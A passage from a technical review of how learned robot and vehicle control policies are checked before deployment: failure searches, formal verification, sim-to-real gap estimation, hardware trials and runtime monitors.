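Researchers have mostly tried these methods on simple driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two of them to a planner from the trucking company Torc Robotics. The planner uses rules and numerical optimisation rather than a learned policy, but a black-box search works the same way on either.

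In the test, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the vehicle's position. The standard deviation of the noise along the road is 1 m plus 2% of the distance, or 2 m at 50 m. The team compared ordinary random noise with adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce noise sequences. It runs the simulation with these sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the model on them and repeats.

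| Method | Final test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random noise | 2,000 | 0% | none found | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 | −1,491 |

The 2,000 runs without a failure took 26 hours and support an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate for this manoeuvre and this noise. The Intelligent Driver Model controlled the front car in the highway case study. It collided in 40.1% of runs when the team tested it with random noise, so a search that works on such a simple model may be of little use on a commercial planner.

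The diffusion model found far fewer collisions, but the noise that caused them was much more probable. Adaptive stress testing mostly repeated one pattern. It also shifted the vehicle's apparent position to the right before the collision, although the collision required only an error to the left.

The search's success also depended heavily on its settings. With two of the four learning rates tested, 3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 96% for the other two. A search that finds few failures may therefore be badly tuned, so its result is weak evidence that the system is safe.

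Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as an upper limit on sensor error and conclude that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe. That conclusion doesn't follow for errors that persist. The model appears to draw each step's error independently, so 2 m errors average out to about 0.4 m over 25 steps. A badly calibrated sensor could be wrong by a constant 1 m, which would not average out.

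### Searching without a probability model

Other methods search for failures without estimating how likely they are. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with random runs of the policy, joins parts of two runs at similar states, and makes small changes to others. It favours runs with low reward, runs in which the policy rates its chosen action only slightly above the next best one, and runs that a separate classifier predicts will fail.

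Zolfagharian notes in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (2024) that searching only for low reward would miss some failures, because a car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more reward.

In the same number of runs, STARLA found more failures than random testing did, with 2,861 versus 2,291 in CartPole and 657 versus 591 in MountainCar. However, failures were easy to find in both environments. In CartPole, the policy failed in about a third of the 6,941 random testing runs.

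In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested much better policies, which failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. Their method, Prior Random Testing, varies only the starting conditions. Engineers first name the values that make the task hardest, such as a cart starting near the edge of its track at high speed. The method starts testing near these values, then places each new test in the largest gap between earlier ones.

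The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure. MDPFuzz is an older method that uses the reward to choose which tests to vary.

| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| MountainCar | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid (a walking robot) | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

In CartPole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so a search can't use the reward to tell where failures might be. In MountainCar, low rewards surround the failures and guide MDPFuzz directly to them, although its figure excludes 2,000 preparatory runs. Prior Random Testing was slower in MountainCar partly because the engineers' guess about the hardest starting point was slightly wrong.

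### Grouping failures and finding the critical moment

Engineers can't easily act on a list of several hundred failing runs until they know which failures have the same cause. Lin, Meng and Zheng ran up to 100,000 evenly spread tests for each of several policies and plotted the starting conditions that led to failure. Most failures formed solid blocks, and policies trained with different algorithms often failed in similar places. Other failures were isolated points that only evenly spread tests could find. Such a map is not feasible for the walking robot, because testing just two values for each of its 47 starting conditions would require more than 10¹⁴ runs.

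STARLA describes failure-prone regions with decision trees. It first groups states for which the policy estimates similar future rewards, which reduced about 250,000 CartPole states to 1,035 groups. It then trains a tree to identify which groups appear in failing runs. One of the tree's rules describes runs in which the cart is close to the right edge while the pole leans to the right. The policy has to push the cart right to keep the pole from falling, which sends the cart off the track.

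In CartPole, the median rule set identified 98.9% of the failing runs, and 98.75% of the runs it flagged did fail. But half of the runs in this test failed. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the same rules would raise about 13 false alarms for every real failure. According to the paper, the rules are not sufficient to assess the risk of deployment.

For the truck, Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of sequences, to 300 failing noise sequences and found three groups. They reconstructed a typical sequence for each group, and these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The patterns had their largest values just before the collision. This suggests that noise matters most at that point, but it shows only that the failing sequences differ most from one another there.

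Engineers can test more directly which moment was critical by replaying a failing run up to a certain step, then continuing from there many times with new random disturbances. Suppose 2 of 200 continuations fail from the state three seconds before the crash, but 140 of 200 fail from the state half a second later. An unsafe transition must then lie between those two states. If full braking from the earlier state prevents the crash, the policy could have avoided it. Replay works even if engineers can't read the simulator's internal state, because the same random seeds reproduce the same run.

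*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy itself. For each camera frame, it measures whether the network relies on irrelevant parts of the image, how uncertain its command is and how abruptly its commands change. The system uses these measurements to find the critical part of the run, and a vision-language model uses them to write a diagnosis, such as a late reaction to an oncoming car. The system then generates new training scenarios based on the diagnosis. The diagnosis is a hypothesis until a test confirms it, for example by making the oncoming car visible earlier.

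Experts can also supply the critical states in advance, and *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses such states to guide adaptive stress testing.

### Bounds from runs, and retraining where they are loose

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* uses simulated runs to bound the failure probability and to decide where the policy needs more training. A neural network compresses each observed image into a few numbers. In this compressed space, the method draws a strict boundary around states that lead to safe runs and a looser one further out. Training then continues from starting states that lead to the uncertain area between the two boundaries.

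The team used 1,000 runs and a confidence level of 99.9%:

| Task | Bounds before | After targeted training | After the same amount of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% | 20% to 45% |
| CartPole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% | 21% to 43% |

The targeted training clearly helped, but a policy that may break its safety rule in 15% of runs is far from ready for use. The bounds are also wide for the number of runs. Counting the failures in 1,000 runs would give the overall rate to within about five percentage points at the same confidence, so the boundaries are more useful for finding where the risk is than for estimating how large it is.

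The upper bounds may also be too low. If no run fails and the boundary has a single parameter, the formula printed in the paper gives a bound of zero, while the theorem it comes from gives 0.69% for 1,000 runs.

### Why a list of failures gives no rate

The 94.6% figure measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not the truck planner's chance of a collision. Despite its title, the study reports no weighted collision rate, so its only evidence of how often the planner would collide is the 2,000 collision-free runs with ordinary noise.

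The number of failures of each type can also be a poor guide to their danger. A search may return 500 crashes that all require an almost impossible series of sensor errors and one that requires only a wet road. A team that fixes the most numerous type first would delay fixing the more dangerous one.

A failure rate applies only to the mix of scenarios used to estimate it. If hard braking in the earlier example became five times as common, crashes would too. With importance sampling, engineers can reuse the old runs by recalculating the weights with the new probabilities. This works only if the policy still behaves the same way within each type of trip and the old runs included every type that now matters.

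### Are adversarial scenarios plausible?

Critics often object that failure searches produce situations no real vehicle would meet. Do and colleagues add that a generator rewarded only for crashes may exploit quirks of the simulator or keep producing one narrow type of crash.

Implausible scenarios do little harm to an estimate of the failure rate, because importance sampling gives them tiny weights. They matter more in a list of failures, so adaptive stress testing rewards likely disturbances. This only partly solves the problem, since the search in the truck study still tended to choose noise that was far less probable than necessary.

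Another answer is to restrict what the search can change. Lin, Meng and Zheng changed only the starting conditions and left the simulation alone once it started. They also checked that other policies could succeed from the hardest starting conditions, so a failure shows a fault in the policy rather than an impossible task.

Warner and colleagues made a similar check afterwards. They classified four of the nine collisions that the diffusion model caused as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 m/s². But the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision on average. The planner may still be at fault in some of the four, since a truck that had braked a second or two earlier might have avoided them.

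All of these answers, except the restriction to starting conditions, depend on knowing how likely unusual events are, and data on those events are the scarcest. If engineers model how hard other drivers brake with a bell curve, braking that exceeds the average by five standard deviations has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. Under a Laplace distribution, which has thicker tails, with the same average and standard deviation, the probability is about 1 in 2,400. If the policy crashes only when drivers brake that hard, the choice of curve changes its estimated crash rate by a factor of almost 1,500. Even under the Laplace distribution, a few thousand recorded braking manoeuvres would contain only one or two such events, too few to measure their frequency with any precision.

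## How checked policies behaved on real machines

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy behaves in the model used to check it and how it behaves on the real machine. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate differences between the two environments from differences in a policy's results. If J_s(π) is the expected return of a policy π in simulation and J_r(π) its expected return on the real machine, they define the performance gap as

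|J_s(π) − J_r(π)|.

A robust policy can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is inaccurate. But the performance gap compares averages, so it can miss rare crashes that happen only on the real machine.

Simulators differ from real machines in many ways. Most simulators treat joints as rigid, but real joints flex. A real battery's voltage drops under load, so the motors deliver less torque than they did in the simulator. Simplified contact models don't capture how a foot or gripper slips. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. Some mismatches are unrelated to physics. In the highway case study, the simulator's "brake" action only lowered a target speed.

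The most direct way to test how well a safety proof predicts behavior on hardware is to try to verify several policies and then run all of them, including those that could not be verified.

### A racing car that steers by lidar

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested a checked policy on an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives along a hallway and takes a 90-degree right turn. Its throttle is fixed, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, so the policy only steers. Ten times a second, the policy receives lidar distances, its only sensor input, and returns a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees.

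The team trained the policies in simulation with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. A policy earned 10 points for every step without a crash and lost 100 for crashing. Outside the turns, it also lost points for sharp steering, because smooth policies are easier to verify.

The safety property is that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway, never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a 7-second run. Seven seconds is enough for the car to take the turn and get roughly to the middle of the next hallway.

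The plant model has to predict both the car's motion and its lidar readings. For the motion, the team used a standard model that treats the car as a bicycle. The lidar readings follow from geometry. If a wall is at distance d and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is d/cos α. Rays almost parallel to a wall make the proof harder. With a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 80 degrees returns 4.3 m and a ray at 81 degrees returns 4.8 m, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading becomes half a metre of uncertainty in the reading. Near a corner, the same ray may hit either of two walls, so the tool has to analyse each case separately.

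The verifier, Verisig, converts the network into a system of differential equations, combines it with the plant model and computes reachable sets with Taylor models. The team divided the starting strip into 0.5 cm pieces, and smaller ones where the proof failed. For the policies that Verisig verified with 21 lidar rays, each piece took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. The network accounted for only about 10% of the total time and the plant model for the rest. The lidar part of the plant model was especially hard, so a faster network verifier alone would have made little difference.

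A full scan from this lidar has 1,081 rays. Verisig completed the proof for seven of twelve policies with 21 rays. For one policy with 41 rays, it completed 98 of 100 pieces. It did not complete the proof for either of the two policies with 61 rays. These speeds are now outdated, since current tools prove the much simpler cruise-control benchmark in seconds.

### Twelve policies in two hallways

The team then ran each of the twelve 21-ray policies on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one. The real hallway has reflective surfaces, and when one deflects a lidar ray, the car receives a reading as if there were no wall in that direction. Each policy made ten runs with most of these surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a looser standard than the 0.3 m clearance required in the proof.

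All of the networks have two hidden layers, with 64 or 128 units each:

| Policy | Verification | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | Proof, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | Proof, 0.2 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | Not finished | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | Not finished | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
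| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | Not finished | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | Not finished | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | Proof, 0.5 cm pieces | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | Proof, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | Proof, 0.5 cm pieces | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | Proof, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | Proof, 0.5 cm pieces | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
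| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | Tool crashed | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| **Seven verified policies** | | **64 of 70** | **47 of 70** |
| **Five other policies** | | **45 of 50** | **29 of 50** |

In the uncovered hallway, one verified policy completed none of its ten runs and another completed two. Their proofs may be correct, but they apply only to a hallway without reflections.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the real environment resembles the model. The results from the covered hallway support a weaker claim, that policies trained in an accurate model mostly work in reality. Verified policies were safe in 91% of runs there and unverified policies in 90%, so the results don't show that verification identifies the safer policies. Verisig ran out of time on four of the five unverified policies and crashed on the fifth, so they may be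 just as safe in the model as the verified ones.

In the uncovered hallway, the verified policies were safe in 67% of runs and the unverified ones in 58%, but the training algorithm explains this difference better than verification does. TD3 policies were safe in 54 of 60 runs, compared with 22 of 60 for DDPG policies. Among the TD3 policies, the verified ones and the unverified one were equally safe, at 90% of runs. Among the DDPG policies, the verified ones were safe in 2 of 20 runs and the unverified ones in 20 of 40. The verified group has the higher overall rate only because five of its seven policies were trained with TD3.

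The effort a proof takes may be more informative than the verdict. Each of the five policies that Verisig could verify with 0.5 cm pieces was safe in 9 of 10 uncovered runs, while the two that required 0.2 cm pieces were safe in a combined 2 of 20. A tool needs small pieces when a small change in the starting position leads to a very different run, and a policy that sensitive probably also reacts strongly to a false lidar reading. However, the first five policies were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the algorithm may again be the real cause.

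The samples are also small. Assuming the runs were independent, six crashes in 70 runs are compatible with a crash rate between about 3% and 18%. For a single policy with one crash in ten runs, the range is from under 1% to about 45%.

### Adding the lidar faults to the model

The team later reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays around the turn. Four policies were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. The same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs in the uncovered hallway. Engineers can therefore use a simulator to find which policies are vulnerable to a known fault, but here they learned about the fault from the real car. The team could not train a policy that tolerated the missing rays.

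*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) used 115 recorded runs of the car to build a model of these faults. One network uses the car's position and the ideal scan to predict which rays will fail, and the model sets those rays to the maximum range. A second network, the denoiser, is meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the policy. With both networks in the closed loop, Verisig proved that one of the TD3 policies takes the turn safely from a 20 cm wide starting strip. The proof had 8,236 pieces that took about three hours each, or nearly three years of processor time.

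This proof covers the reflections that the first one left out, but only as the fault model represents them. The version of the model used in the proof predicted all 21 rays correctly in 87% of the scans the team had trained it on. For the 128-unit DDPG policy that crashed in all ten uncovered runs, the model predicted that 29% of runs would be safe. The paper describes this policy as verified, but the 2019 verification never finished for it. The team left testing the verified system on the real car to future work.

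### Learned policies on a highway and on four legs

Other learned policies have run on real machines with simulation and hand-written rules as their main safeguards. Lichtlé and colleagues designed their traffic-smoothing policy for a stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the CIRCLES research consortium tested several controllers there on 100 cars during the morning rush hour on five days in November 2022. The controllers included reinforcement learning policies, and the test was the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024).

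Lichtlé and colleagues checked their policy in simulation on six recorded drives not used for training. They also added cars that cut in and out, which the training did not include. Fuel savings were over 15% when one car in 25 used the policy, but this figure comes from these simulations, not from the road.

The main safeguard is the rule that makes the car brake when the calculated time to collision falls to six seconds. The calculation assumes the car is driving faster than it is, which adds a safety margin. If both cars drive at 30 m/s, the car starts braking when the gap falls below 30 m.

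That gap is too short for an emergency stop. The rule limits braking to 3 m/s², so the car needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² from the same speed, it stops within 56 m, so the gap would have to be at least 94 m to prevent a collision. The rule therefore depends on a driver, or another system, that can brake harder. In the Nashville trial, the cars ran at automation level 2, which requires a driver to supervise at all times, so the trial tested the policy, the rule and the driver together.

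Five mornings with 100 cars is also a small sample for judging safety. It gives at most 500 car-mornings, divided among several controllers. Even if no car crashed, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the crash rate at 0.6% per car per morning.

In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a four-legged robot whose policy had learned to walk in simulation. In each run, they gave the robot a target velocity (forward, sideways and turning) and measured for two seconds how far its actual velocity was from the target. They tried 200 targets on the real robot and repeated each one in the simulator for a direct comparison.

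The correlation between real and simulated tracking errors was only 0.07. The simulator was good enough to train a policy that could run on the robot, but it barely predicted which commands the robot would follow badly. Although the test did not measure falls, a team using this simulator to search for dangerous commands might well search in the wrong places.

Aljalbout and colleagues report that policies trained largely in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing. This shows that such policies can work on real machines even at the limits of the machines' performance, but a policy can win races and still crash more often than would be acceptable near people.

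### Bounding the error of the model

If engineers knew how wrong their model could be at each step, they could include that error in a proof. Let f(x, u) be the next state that a simple model predicts after action u in state x, and let f̂(x, u) be the next state of a more realistic system. A simulation-gap function γ satisfies

|f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state and action, with a separate bound for each state variable. A controller that stays safe under every error up to γ in the simple model is then also safe on the more realistic system. A reachability tool could use the bound for a learned policy by widening its computed set by γ at every step.

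*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) measures the simulator's error on a grid of states and actions and trains a neural network whose output stays above all the measurements. It then adds a margin for the points in between, based on how fast the error and the network's output can change. The guarantee requires true upper limits on these rates of change, but the method estimates the limit for the error from data.

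One of the paper's tests uses a wheeled robot that can also move sideways. A controller designed with the simple model hit an obstacle, while one that allowed for the gap reached its target. However, the bound is loose. In one direction, the network's output is at most 0.11 m and the margin from the paper's formula adds about 0.2 m, which together are about as far as the robot can drive in one control step.

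The "more realistic system" was the Gazebo simulator in this test and the PyBullet simulator in a second test, with a pendulum. The controllers were computed from the model rather than learned.

Realistic simulators also include randomness, and ignoring it can lead to collisions. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested two controllers on a simulated TurtleBot in Gazebo, running each 1,000 times from the same starting point. The controller based on an earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, collided in 44 runs. The controller based on their new function, which bounds the error in the average next state, had no collisions. By the 3/n rule, its collision rate from that starting point in that simulator is probably below 0.3%.

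The formal guarantee is less convincing than this result. It gives a 95.95% probability that the average path is safe, but an average path can clear an obstacle by 10 cm while individual runs stray by 20 cm and hit it. The proof also appears to establish the probability for each state and action separately, rather than for all the states and actions along a path together. As printed, the bound allows position errors of about 0.11 m per step, although the robot can move only 0.01 m per step. No controller could correct such errors in the worst case, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

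Both papers leave measurements on real machines to future work. These would be difficult to collect with the same method because the TurtleBot study requires a sampled starting state within 0.017 (in metres and radians) of every possible combination of position and heading. That takes about 13 million starting states on a cubic grid.

### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Other researchers do use hardware, but they estimate a policy's average performance instead of bounding the error at every step. They run the same tasks on the real robot and in simulation, then use the differences to correct a much larger number of simulated runs:

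estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result).

For example, suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 60 tasks on the robot and in 80% of the same tasks in simulation. If it succeeds in 78% of 1,000 further simulated tasks, subtracting the 10-point difference gives an estimate of 68% for the real robot. This correction removes the error if the simulator overestimates success by the same amount on every task, but it is uncertain if the difference varies a lot from task to task.

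Luo and colleagues also scale the simulated results to make the estimate as precise as possible. With n paired runs, k further simulated runs and a correlation ρ between real and simulated results, the variance of the estimate is

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n)

times the variance from the real runs alone. Even with unlimited simulation, a correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the real runs.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested a related method, SureSim, on a real Franka Panda arm that picks up toy kitchen items. Its policies learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The table combines their results with those of Luo and colleagues:

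| Test | Paired real tests | Correlation | Real tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | About 83% |
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, general policy, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The car's simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so each simulated run closely matches a real one. With simulation, 138 real runs estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle as precisely as 807 real runs would have without it. That average was about 10 m, but it doesn't show how often the distance falls to zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages may miss safety-critical cases and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

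For the four-legged robot, a small network was trained to predict the real error from the simulated error and the target velocity. This raised the correlation with the real error from 0.07 to 0.62. By the paper's calculation, 145 real runs paired with simulated ones would then be as informative as 200 real runs alone. However, training the network took another 50 real runs, which brings the total to 195, so the saving is negligible unless the team can reuse the network.

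The methods also differ in how reliable their confidence intervals are. SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of tests if the team draws the tasks at random from those the robot will face. The arm study met this condition only approximately, because its extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones. Luo and colleagues use intervals that rely on a variance estimated from the data. When Badithela and colleagues tried this kind of interval in a comparison between two simulators, adding simulated runs sometimes made it contain the true value less often.

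*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that does not require a simulator that resembles reality. Before each real run, a collection of simulators predicts whether the result will be above or below the current estimate. Runs with more confident predictions get more weight, and simulators that predict well gain influence over time.

The team tried this on a real SO-ARM101 arm that moves a bucket by about 10 cm. Most collections gave a more accurate estimate of the placement error than a plain average, but a deliberately biased one did not. The evidence is thin because the comparisons used heavily overlapping groups of 30 runs, drawn from the same 119 runs that supplied the reference value. The team also tested a humanoid robot with a reinforcement learning policy, but used a simulator with fixed settings in place of the real world.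 There is no proof yet that the practical version of the method is accurate. A follow-up, *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026), adds confidence intervals that remain valid even if a team checks the results after every run and stops whenever it likes, though its examples are synthetic.

None of these estimators solves the problem of rare failures. If a policy completes 60 paired runs without a failure in either setting, every difference is zero, and so is the correction. Yet the real failure rate could be almost 5%. Further simulated runs would not reveal a fault that the simulator leaves out, such as a reflected lidar ray.

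## Pre-deployment checks in engineering practice

A team that wants to release a learned policy has to combine several kinds of checks, because each leaves gaps that another can fill. The order of the checks affects the total effort. A failure search may take only hours and can show that a proof attempt would be pointless, while a failure estimate no longer applies once the team retrains the policy. It therefore makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and are likely to change the policy, and to leave the more demanding ones until the policy is final.

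### An order of checks for one release

Suppose a warehouse robot drives at up to 1 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². Its policy reads a lidar and chooses speed and steering ten times a second. The robot must always stay at least 0.3 m from the shelves. The following order would work for such a robot:

| Stage | What it hands to the next stage | What should block the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define operating conditions and safety properties | Written limits on speed, floors, sensors and surroundings; properties that a program can check; a plant model; a target failure rate | A property that a program cannot evaluate, or a simulator that does not match the written limits |
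| 2. Search for failures | Failing runs that the team can replay, grouped by cause | An avoidable failure that nobody has repaired |
| 3. Map unsafe regions | The regions where the policy acts unsafely, and how often the robot visits each | An unsafe region that the robot visits, with no repair or backup behaviour |
| 4. Repair | A new version of the policy | An old failure that returns, or a new one |
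| 5. Prove what is provable | Proofs with their assumptions, and a list of undecided cases | A confirmed counterexample within the operating conditions |
| 6. Estimate the remaining risk | An upper bound on the failure probability of this exact version | A bound above the target |
| 7. Test on hardware | Recorded runs, and measured errors of the model and sensors | A broken safety property, or a measurement outside the range that the proofs assume |
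| 8. Release with a runtime monitor | Logs of interventions and near misses | A monitor that reacts too slowly, or a fallback that nobody has tested |

Every later result depends on the operating conditions. For this robot, they might be dry, level floors, aisles at least 2 m wide and shelves that the lidar can see. The team should first compare the simulator with this description. In the highway case study, a mismatch of this kind meant the proof did not apply to the supplied networks.

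The team repeats the cycle of searching, mapping and repairing until searches stop finding new types of failure. A search can also find nothing because its settings are bad, as the truck study showed, so the team should test the search itself. One way is to plant a fault in a copy of the policy, such as ignoring obstacles on the left at certain speeds, and check whether the search finds it.

An inconclusive verification result need not block a release, but the risk estimate has to cover the undecided cases. A counterexample is more serious, although the team should first check that it could occur in operation.

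The team needs to estimate risk on scenarios it did not use in the repair. Otherwise, it mostly measures how well it fixed the failures it already knew about.

Testing many versions of a policy also raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. Suppose the team accepts any policy that completes 3,000 random runs without a failure. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 5% chance of passing. But if the team retrains it 20 times without making it any safer, and tests every version, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Doubling the test to 6,000 runs lowers this chance to about 5%.

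Hardware trials cannot confirm a small failure rate, because even 100 trips without a collision leave an upper bound of 3% on the collision rate. They are much better at exposing wrong assumptions. A single braking test can show, for example, that a robot assumed in the proofs to brake at 1 m/s² brakes at only 0.8 m/s² on a dusty floor, which increases its stopping distance at full speed from 50 cm to 62.5 cm.

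### What a runtime monitor can take over

A runtime monitor can enforce some properties whatever the policy does. At full speed, the robot travels 10 cm between decisions, needs another 50 cm to stop, and must stay at least 30 cm from shelves. The monitor can therefore enforce this clearance by braking whenever a shelf is within 90 cm in the direction of travel. At 0.2 m/s, the braking threshold falls to 34 cm, so the robot can still approach a shelf slowly.

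With such a monitor, the team needs a proof for the braking rule but not for the network, which can be any size. In the highway study, this approach prevented every crash in a test that the network alone had almost always failed.

The earlier checks are still necessary because the monitor may fail in the same situations as the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous decision on one trip in 100, and the monitor misses one dangerous decision in 1,000. If these errors are independent, a collision happens on one trip in 100,000. But if a tenth of the policy's dangerous decisions come from lidar faults that also prevent the monitor from detecting the danger, the rate rises to about one trip in 1,000. In that case, a second sensor for the monitor would help more than a better braking rule.

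Some industries require this kind of separation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that discussed 11 case studies. One covers a robot for inspecting nuclear facilities. The robot's safety system must be physically separate from and independent of its control system.

A monitor also needs a safe action to fall back on. A warehouse robot can stop, but a drone cannot simply switch off mid-flight. In another of the case studies, a drone inspects underground mines without GPS and may lose its signal. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land, a complex manoeuvre that the team also had to check.

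Frequent interventions by the monitor can also cause problems. If the monitor stops the robot in front of a shelf and the policy keeps commanding it to drive forward, the robot stays there. A policy trained without the monitor may never have learned how to get out of this situation. The team should therefore test the policy with the monitor on, to see how the whole system behaves, and with it off, to see how much the system relies on the monitor.

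After release, a team can use the monitor's log to see that a policy is getting into danger more often, even before it crashes. The European Commission tested warning signs of such danger on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a driving dataset, according to an October summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving. A team that acted on every short gap would still get many false alarms, because normal driving is much more common than crashing.

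### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining usually changes most of the weights in a network, so even a small repair produces an unchecked policy. The old network's proofs, map of unsafe regions, estimated failure probability and hardware trials no longer apply to it.

Evidence about the machine and its surroundings remains valid after the policy is retrained, including the operating conditions, the safety properties, braking measurements and the proof of the monitor's rule. The failing runs are also still useful as tests, because the team can replay each one with the new policy. This is a good reason to base as much of the safety argument as possible on parts that retraining doesn't change.

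Recorded perception errors may not carry over, because the new policy may approach the shelves from different angles.

The team also has to repeat some checks if it changes the hardware but not the policy, for example if a slower computer makes the policy act less often.

### What practitioners use and find impractical

*From Research to Practice* examines testing at one long-established car company. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions, and five rated them from one to five for importance and urgency. The researchers then searched for papers on the two highest-rated questions, selected 17 of the 1,389 they initially found, and presented them to 21 practitioners, including engineers, testers and system architects.

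The two top questions, both rated 4.4, concern end-to-end systems, in which a single network turns camera images into driving decisions. One is how this design changes testing, and the other is how to argue that the testing is complete. The credibility of simulators and the sim-to-real gap came next, at 4.2. With five raters, the difference between 4.4 and 4.2 is a single point from one person, so the exact order means little. How to reuse safety evidence across rapid retraining and software updates scored 3.8.

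Of the 17 papers, 16 generate difficult driving scenarios. The practitioners found most of them relevant, but had clear preferences:

| Method | Practitioners' view |
|---|---|
| Subset simulation with realistic traffic | The company already uses similar techniques, but scenarios with many parameters are a problem |
| Calculating the hardest situations that a car could still handle | Highly valuable and close to current work |
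| Comparing two versions of a system to find new errors | Could support testing after updates |
| Training surrounding cars to create dangerous situations together | Highly relevant, and fits the company's efforts to train planners with reinforcement learning |
| Evolving scenarios with a search algorithm | Promising, but many of the company's scenarios are recordings that it cannot yet modify freely |
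| Searching for any broken requirement, such as speeding | Hard to interpret and possibly unrealistic |
| Changing individual pixels in camera images | Unclear whether a real camera would ever record such changes |

The practitioners valued realism more than the number of failures found. In one attack that seems artificial, a printed pattern on a pedestrian's T-shirt misleads the car. The practitioners took it seriously because they had seen similar failures, in which their perception system partly or entirely missed pedestrians whose clothes blended into the background.

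Complexity was another obstacle. A method that chains together several networks and simulators may work in a paper but be hard for a company to fit into its existing tools and maintain.

None of the 17 methods formally verifies a network. This does not show that the company has rejected formal verification, because the review included only papers on testing end-to-end driving systems. The review also covers only one company.

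Farrell and colleagues report on their June 2024 workshop, which had 30 participants. The participants they list are mostly academics, many of whom develop formal methods. Farrell and colleagues see progress in proofs about neural networks in isolation, but consider it an open problem to turn such proofs into guarantees for a whole system. They find the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can limit what the machine will encounter.

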